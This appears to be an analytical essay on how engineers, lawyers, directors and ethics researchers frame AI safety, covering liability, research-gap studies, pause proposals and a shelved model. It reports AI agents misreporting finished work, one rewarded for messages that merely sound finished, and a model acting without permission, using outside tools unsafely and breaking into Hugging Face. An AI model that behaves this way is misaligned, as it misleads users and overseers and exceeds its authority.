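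Now suppose the developer wants to promise that its model will never help anyone build a weapon. Even if it sincerely believes this, it may have a 25% chance of being wrong, which would make the expected cost £750,000. It will probably drop the promise, but customers lose little when a company stops guaranteeing something it can't know. Promises about the company's own conduct, such as who tests a model and when it will publish the results, are more useful to customers and much safer for the company to make.

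Staying silent doesn't fully protect a company either. Leaving out an important fact can be deceptive. Even if a company has promised nothing, the FTC can call a practice unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers can't reasonably avoid and that its benefits don't outweigh. Anthropic has warned that the investigation may lead to changes in how the company designs its models, so it could affect products as well as advertisements.

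The worry is more serious for voluntary disclosures. Arkansas's complaint cites the July break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI itself had disclosed. A developer whose disclosures are cited in a lawsuit has a reason to disclose less. OpenAI says it will keep sharing details of such cases, but relying on that would be unwise, and mandatory incident reporting is a better safeguard.

There is little direct evidence yet about how AI developers will respond if regulators enforce their safety promises, but privacy offers a precedent. The FTC began enforcing websites' privacy promises in the late 1990s. Companies kept publishing privacy policies, partly because laws such as California's required them to, but many wrote them so broadly that they promised very little. AI developers could write their safety frameworks just as broadly, even in the states that now require them.

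## What the legal and business framing leaves out, and what it adds

Regulators can punish a developer for breaking a promise about safety, but that doesn't cover dangers the developer never mentions. Lawyers and directors rarely mention some of AI's dangers. Engineers and people who study AI's effects on society leave things out too. Three teams have measured some of these omissions by counting what researchers and developers write about.

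### What researchers study

AI safety and AI ethics are largely separate research fields. Safety researchers mostly ask how models behave, as an engineer would, while ethics researchers ask who gets hurt, which is closer to a citizen's concern. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 1,780 safety papers with 1,775 ethics papers, all available by July 2025. The safety papers came from an existing collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers, and the ethics papers from the field's two main conferences.

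Some concerns appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics researchers wrote about injustice, software that manages workers, and people who have no way to challenge an automated decision. Safety researchers wrote about catastrophes, agents that improve themselves, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer. Both fields studied opaque models, bad benchmarks and weak governance. But ethics researchers treated governance mainly as a way to assign liability and keep companies accountable, which is closer to how lawyers see it than how engineers do.

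Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh then had a language model score how far each paper dealt with the other field's concerns. They classed 95.4% of the papers as "disengagement" and found only 59 that seriously tried to connect the two fields' problems. They describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but these scores can't show intent. A paper on fairer credit scoring counts as disengaged if it never mentions rogue AI, even though rogue AI may be irrelevant to its topic. Their finding that 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field is simpler and more convincing.

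*Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searched for keywords in developers' documents about seven families of models, including GPT, Gemini and Claude, and in papers from leading AI conferences. False information and discrimination were the main safety topics at the conferences, followed by malicious use and then violent, sexual or illegal content. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 concerned AI safety, but only ten dealt with harm to users' thinking or mental health. The search found two papers on addiction and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities people stop practising because AI does the work. Keyword searches miss papers that use unusual words, but even if this one missed nine in ten papers on these harms, the true total would be about 100, or 0.6% of all the 2025 papers.

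The third count, *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), compares companies with universities. It covers 9,439 papers on generative AI published between January 2020 and March 2025 by researchers at five companies and six American universities. The team classed 1,178 of them as research on safety or reliability. Companies concentrated on aligning and testing models before release. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with any of the high-risk subjects the team searched for, which included medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion.

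| Subject | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 |
| False output and coding errors | 28 | 24 |
| Hiring, advertising and marketing | 16 | 5 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 |

The counts split the credit for joint papers. The copyright count is probably too low, because the search terms left out "memorisation", engineers' usual term for a model reproducing its training data. Companies may also study these subjects without publishing the results. Even so, five papers is very few given that AI developers faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits at the time.

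Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that some harms get so little attention because companies start with the risks that regulations cover and those that put customers off. An offensive sentence is also easier to spot than a slow loss of skill, and academics tend to follow the industry. If regulation decides what gets studied, then lawyers have been setting part of the engineers' agenda. The evidence for this is mixed. Discrimination in hiring is illegal in many countries, yet Strauss and colleagues found that companies' attention to bias had waned. They blame commercial incentives and a philosophy that puts human extinction first, but their counts can't separate those explanations from others.

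### What counts as safety

Engineers have traditionally called a system safe if it poses no unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment, the three things Guide 51 covers. Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people now use the word much more broadly in discussing AI. They borrow the term "concept creep" from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who noticed that words for harm tend to spread to new kinds of behaviour and to milder cases. "Bullying" once meant repeated, deliberate aggression among children, and now covers shunning a colleague at work. In the same way, "safety" has spread to new kinds of harm, such as systemic injustice and human extinction, and to milder harms, such as a chatbot leaving users feeling low.

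Fearnley and Habli think a wider meaning of "safety" can help, because it forces a developer that calls its model safe to explain which harms it has in mind. They don't say that the widening has gone too far. But if every problem is a safety problem, the word stops guiding anyone's work, and a company can more easily present an improvement in its model's abilities as an improvement in safety.

After the 2023 AI Safety Summit, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to cover "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar objection, asking readers to imagine America's workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and look after laid-off workers. But that agency can ignore discrimination because another US agency handles it. A narrow definition of AI safety does little damage where somebody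 else is responsible for the harms it excludes, as with discriminatory hiring tools, though it is hard to say who is responsible for a harm like deskilling.

A loose definition can also hide disagreements. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights with a California bill that was later vetoed. The blueprint treated discrimination as a safety matter, while the bill was mainly about mass casualties and huge financial losses. A model could satisfy one and fail the other. Wang thinks the vagueness helps groups with different aims work together, but wants them to keep asking "safety for whom?"

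Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) that technical accounts are too narrow even for the traditional kind of safety. The paper responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, the predecessor of the one by Bengio and colleagues. Dobbe draws on system safety, an engineering discipline that has dealt with hazards in software-run systems for decades, and particularly on Nancy Leveson's work. In this discipline, a model can be reliable on its own, but safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who operate it and the rules they follow.

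Dobbe gives examples to show that reliability and safety can each exist without the other. A facial recognition system that never makes a mistake can help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots get updates and train for sudden changes. The refund disaster fits this view well, because the retailer would have kept all its records if the same unreliable model had not had the password.

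Dobbe also objects that the report discusses malfunctions in terms of what users intended, although ordinary users can't be expected to spot the faults and developers often can. The report lists job losses, environmental damage and market concentration among AI's risks, but most of its remedies are technical. Dobbe's own worries include environmental damage, deepening inequality, and the power AI gives its owners over democracies and how other people live. He calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron and thinks many safety-critical jobs need simpler software.

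His argument about whole systems is convincing, but he may underrate what a better model can do. A developer can't rewrite the procedures of every shop that uses its model, but it can train the model to report when it hasn't finished, which would help all of them at once. The weather example also depends on pilots finding out quickly that a forecast was wrong, whereas the refund agent's errors stayed hidden for nine days because the agent had reported that all was well.

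### Ten concerns compared

The table rates ten concerns in each account. "Central" means that a concern is a main subject of the source named, "marginal" that it has a minor role, and "absent" that it appears barely or not at all. The ratings are judgements, and they compare different kinds of evidence. The evidence for engineers is mostly research papers, while the evidence for lawyers and directors is cases, laws and filings. The societal account is represented mostly by ethics research.

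| Concern | Technical account | Legal and business framing | Societal account |
|---|---|---|---|
| False output | Central: Chalkidis and Søgaard | Central: *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | Central: Chalkidis and Søgaard |
| Discrimination | Central: Chalkidis and Søgaard | Central: *Mobley v. Workday* | Central: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| Copyright | Marginal: Strauss and colleagues | Central: Allen | Marginal: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
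| Malicious use | Central: Chalkidis and Søgaard | Central: Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Marginal: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| Deceptive model behaviour | Central: Fearnley and Habli | Marginal: California's SB 53 | Absent: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| Loss of human control | Central: Fearnley and Habli | Marginal: New York's RAISE Act | Marginal: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| Job loss | Marginal: Dobbe | Absent: Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Central: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
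| Environmental damage | Marginal: Dobbe | Absent: Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues | Central: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |
| Concentration of power | Marginal: Dobbe | Marginal: Nolan | Central: Dobbe |
| Dependence on AI | Absent: Chalkidis and Søgaard | Marginal: Chakravorti | Marginal: Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh |

Several of these ratings could reasonably change. Discrimination is central at the big AI conferences but would be marginal if the column covered only companies' own research. Anthropic's prospectus mentions lost jobs and the environmental effects of data centres, so "absent" describes the Maastricht team's sample of filings better than every company. The ethics papers on labour cover working conditions as well as lost jobs. Some of the ethics papers that discuss loss of control argue that the worry is exaggerated.

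In each of the four concerns that are central for lawyers and directors, a particular person or company loses something. An airline passenger loses money, an applicant loses a chance of a job, an author loses a licence fee, and a hacked company loses its data. Dependence on AI is not central in any of the columns, although Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that the public talks about it a good deal.

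### Harm without a claimant

Suppose 100,000 trainee bookkeepers let a chatbot check their accounts. After five years they are slightly worse at spotting errors than earlier trainees were, which costs their employers an average of £200 a year per bookkeeper, or £20 million a year in total. No employer can point to an error that a better-trained bookkeeper would have caught. The bookkeepers can't prove what they would have learned, and they chose to use the chatbot, so nobody is in a position to bring a claim for the loss.

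By contrast, each of the 5,000 applicants whom the hiring tool wrongly rejected would have a complaint if she knew what had happened, so better disclosure could turn them into claimants. It would help the bookkeepers much less, and would do almost nothing about the concentration of power, where society as a whole bears the loss.

Public authorities can partly fill this gap, because attorneys general can sue and legislators can impose duties without waiting for a claimant. But they still have to notice the harm, and the state committees' reports suggest that officials notice some harms much more easily than others.

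Claimants can also draw attention to a harm before researchers do. Strauss and colleagues note that Character Technologies faced lawsuits over chatbots that were allegedly addictive by design, while none of the company or university papers on related behaviour that they counted covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. But a lawsuit usually needs a severe injury, such as a teenager's death, so courts rarely hear about smaller harms spread across many users, such as seeing friends a little less often.

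### Causes that no duty describes

Two refund agents could each falsely tell 10% of customers that their money is on its way, one because a software fault cuts off the end of its log and the other because its training rewarded closing messages that sounded finished. A lawyer would see the same false statement and the same loss in both cases.

An engineer would treat the two problems very differently. She could repair the log in an afternoon. If she penalised the second agent for every false message a grader caught, complaints might fall from ten in a hundred to four. That could be because the agent had become more honest or because its false messages had become harder to catch. Either way, the retailer's claims would fall and its insurance premium might too, so the director would conclude that the money had been well spent.

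Safety researchers have methods for telling these possibilities apart, such as tracing which parts of a network produce an answer or monitoring the reasoning a model writes down before it acts. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found most such methods only in the safety papers. The laws for large developers require them to assess catastrophic risks and publish a framework, but not to find out why a model misreports a refund.

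This omission makes sense because a statute that named a particular training fault would probably be out of date within a year, while a general duty of reasonable care can cover whatever engineers learn. But reasonable care requires only precautions that somebody knows how to take. If nobody knows how to remove a dangerous tendency from a model, a developer can take every reasonable precaution and still release a model that has it.

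### Whether to build it at all

A liability lawyer can advise a developer on how to train and sell a model carefully, but the developer is unlikely to ask her whether anyone should train it. Kaminski complained that risk regulation starts from much the same assumption, that the model will be trained. Whether to train it at all became an unusually public question in 2026.

In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, OpenAI's Sam Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other industry leaders called for slower development and stronger safety measures, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, but his November essay, *We Must Pace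 the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes letting the government block risky training and suggests that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September, would outlaw AI that far exceeds human abilities and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development, but it has not become law. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) objects that the bill would catch existing systems.

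Amodei assumes that developers will build more powerful models and wants them to do it more slowly, with more testing. Most of his plan would be familiar to a risk manager, except that the government could refuse permission. Sanders and Casar would instead ban some systems in advance, however carefully developers might build them.

A company's board is badly placed to settle this. Suppose five developers each have an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does is about 4.9% (1 − 0.99⁵). If one developer stops, it gives up all its revenue and the chance falls to about 3.9%, or by less if its customers and engineers move to the other four. Even a board that cares deeply about humanity might decide to carry on. If all five stop, the danger from them disappears, but a company can't order its competitors to stop.

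The case for a ban is strongest if nobody can show, before a dangerous model exists, that safeguards will work. But a ban also gives up whatever good such models would have done, and developers in other countries might ignore it. Lawyers can help draft the ban's definitions and work out how to enforce them, but neither lawyers nor engineers have special authority on whether the models' benefits are worth the danger.

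The question also comes up on a smaller scale. The citizen asked whether a shop should let an agent handle refunds at all, and Dobbe asks whether general-purpose AI should be used in safety-critical work at all. A retailer can decide about refunds by itself, as long as someone raises the question before the agent gets access.

### What law and business add

Smyth and colleagues found that agents regularly overstate their work, but a research paper can't refund people who relied on such an agent or require developers to respond by a particular date. Jake Moffatt knew nothing about how Air Canada's chatbot worked, but his legal claim against the airline got him C$812.

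People who write about AI's effects on society are good at noticing who suffers, but they often address their demands to "companies" or "society", so everyone can wait for someone else to act. The AI Act, by contrast, will make the provider of a hiring tool name the people responsible. Ethics researchers also complain that people often have no recourse against an automated decision. Courts and regulators know how to provide recourse, though it can take years, as in *Mobley*.

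Without a deadline, a safety problem can stay on a list of future work indefinitely. From January, a large developer will have 72 hours to report a critical incident to New York. Legislators can move deadlines, but they have to do it in public, as the EU did with its high-risk rules.

Critics of the framing most dislike its focus on money, and the risk register that scored 5,000 rejected applicants at zero shows why. But someone has to pay the clerk who checks refunds, and an estimate of how much the checks save makes that expense easier to approve.

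Strauss and colleagues suggest using lawsuits to decide what to study, since each one describes something that allegedly went wrong in real use. Outside researchers have few other ways to learn about these failures, because companies hold the logs. But the threat of a lawsuit gives companies a reason to keep those logs private.

Strauss and colleagues propose that academics get limited samples of these records, accredited auditors get fuller access, and regulators can demand whatever they need. Companies that shared data would get some legal protection. The model is banking law, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions and shields them from being sued for doing so. This seems sensible if the protection covers only the act of sharing, because victims would lose their best evidence if it also covered the harm that the records revealed.

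### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It was not always honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe. The refund agent had nearly the same two faults.

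An engineer would record both changes, try to measure them, and look for their cause in the training. She would also compare the model with its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's "critical" level of cybersecurity ability, which means that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI released it anyway, but limited its most powerful hacking abilities to a small group of trusted testers.

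It can make sense to release the model that is expert at hacking and hold back the one that exaggerates, because a developer can restrict access to a hacking tool, while a habit of misreporting could turn up in any task for any customer. A safety framework that sets thresholds only for dangerous abilities would not detect that habit. The engineer's tests did, although they don't show how much dishonesty is too much.

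A liability lawyer would find no claimant and no loss, because no customers had the model. She might warn OpenAI that it has now publicly said it can test for these faults. If it later sold a model that had them, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have known.

A director would start with the cost of the delay. Suppose customers would have given the model a billion tasks a month, and its rate of false reports would have been one percentage point higher than its predecessor's, adding 10 million false reports a month. If one in ten of those cost the customer $100, the total harm would be $100 million a month. Under OpenAI's standard terms, business customers would bear most of their share of that harm themselves. If the model would have brought OpenAI an extra $50 million a month, a board that counted only the company's own money would probably have released it.

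OpenAI didn't release the model, so on figures like these it must have been considering something else as well. It may have worried about its reputation, since its models had broken into Hugging Face in July and Florida was already suing it. It was also about to sign the White House accord. Or its leaders may have thought that releasing the model would be wrong. Outsiders can't tell which of these mattered, and the answer affects how much to expect the next developer to do the same. Zeff calls the case rare.

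The citizen would notice that OpenAI alone decided to shelve the model. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed the decision only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. The people whose files the model might have deleted had no part in setting that bar, nor did anyone who might have benefited from a more capable model. The citizen could also ask whether OpenAI's own staff still use the model. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wants development to be safe "no matter whether that's in the company" or after release, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test, before any release. Without the engineer, the citizen can't judge whether the model was really worse.

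OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, according to Mowshowitz's newsletter. None of the three state laws for large developers sets a minimum for how honestly a model must report its own work, so it was again largely up to OpenAI to decide whether the new model was honest enough.
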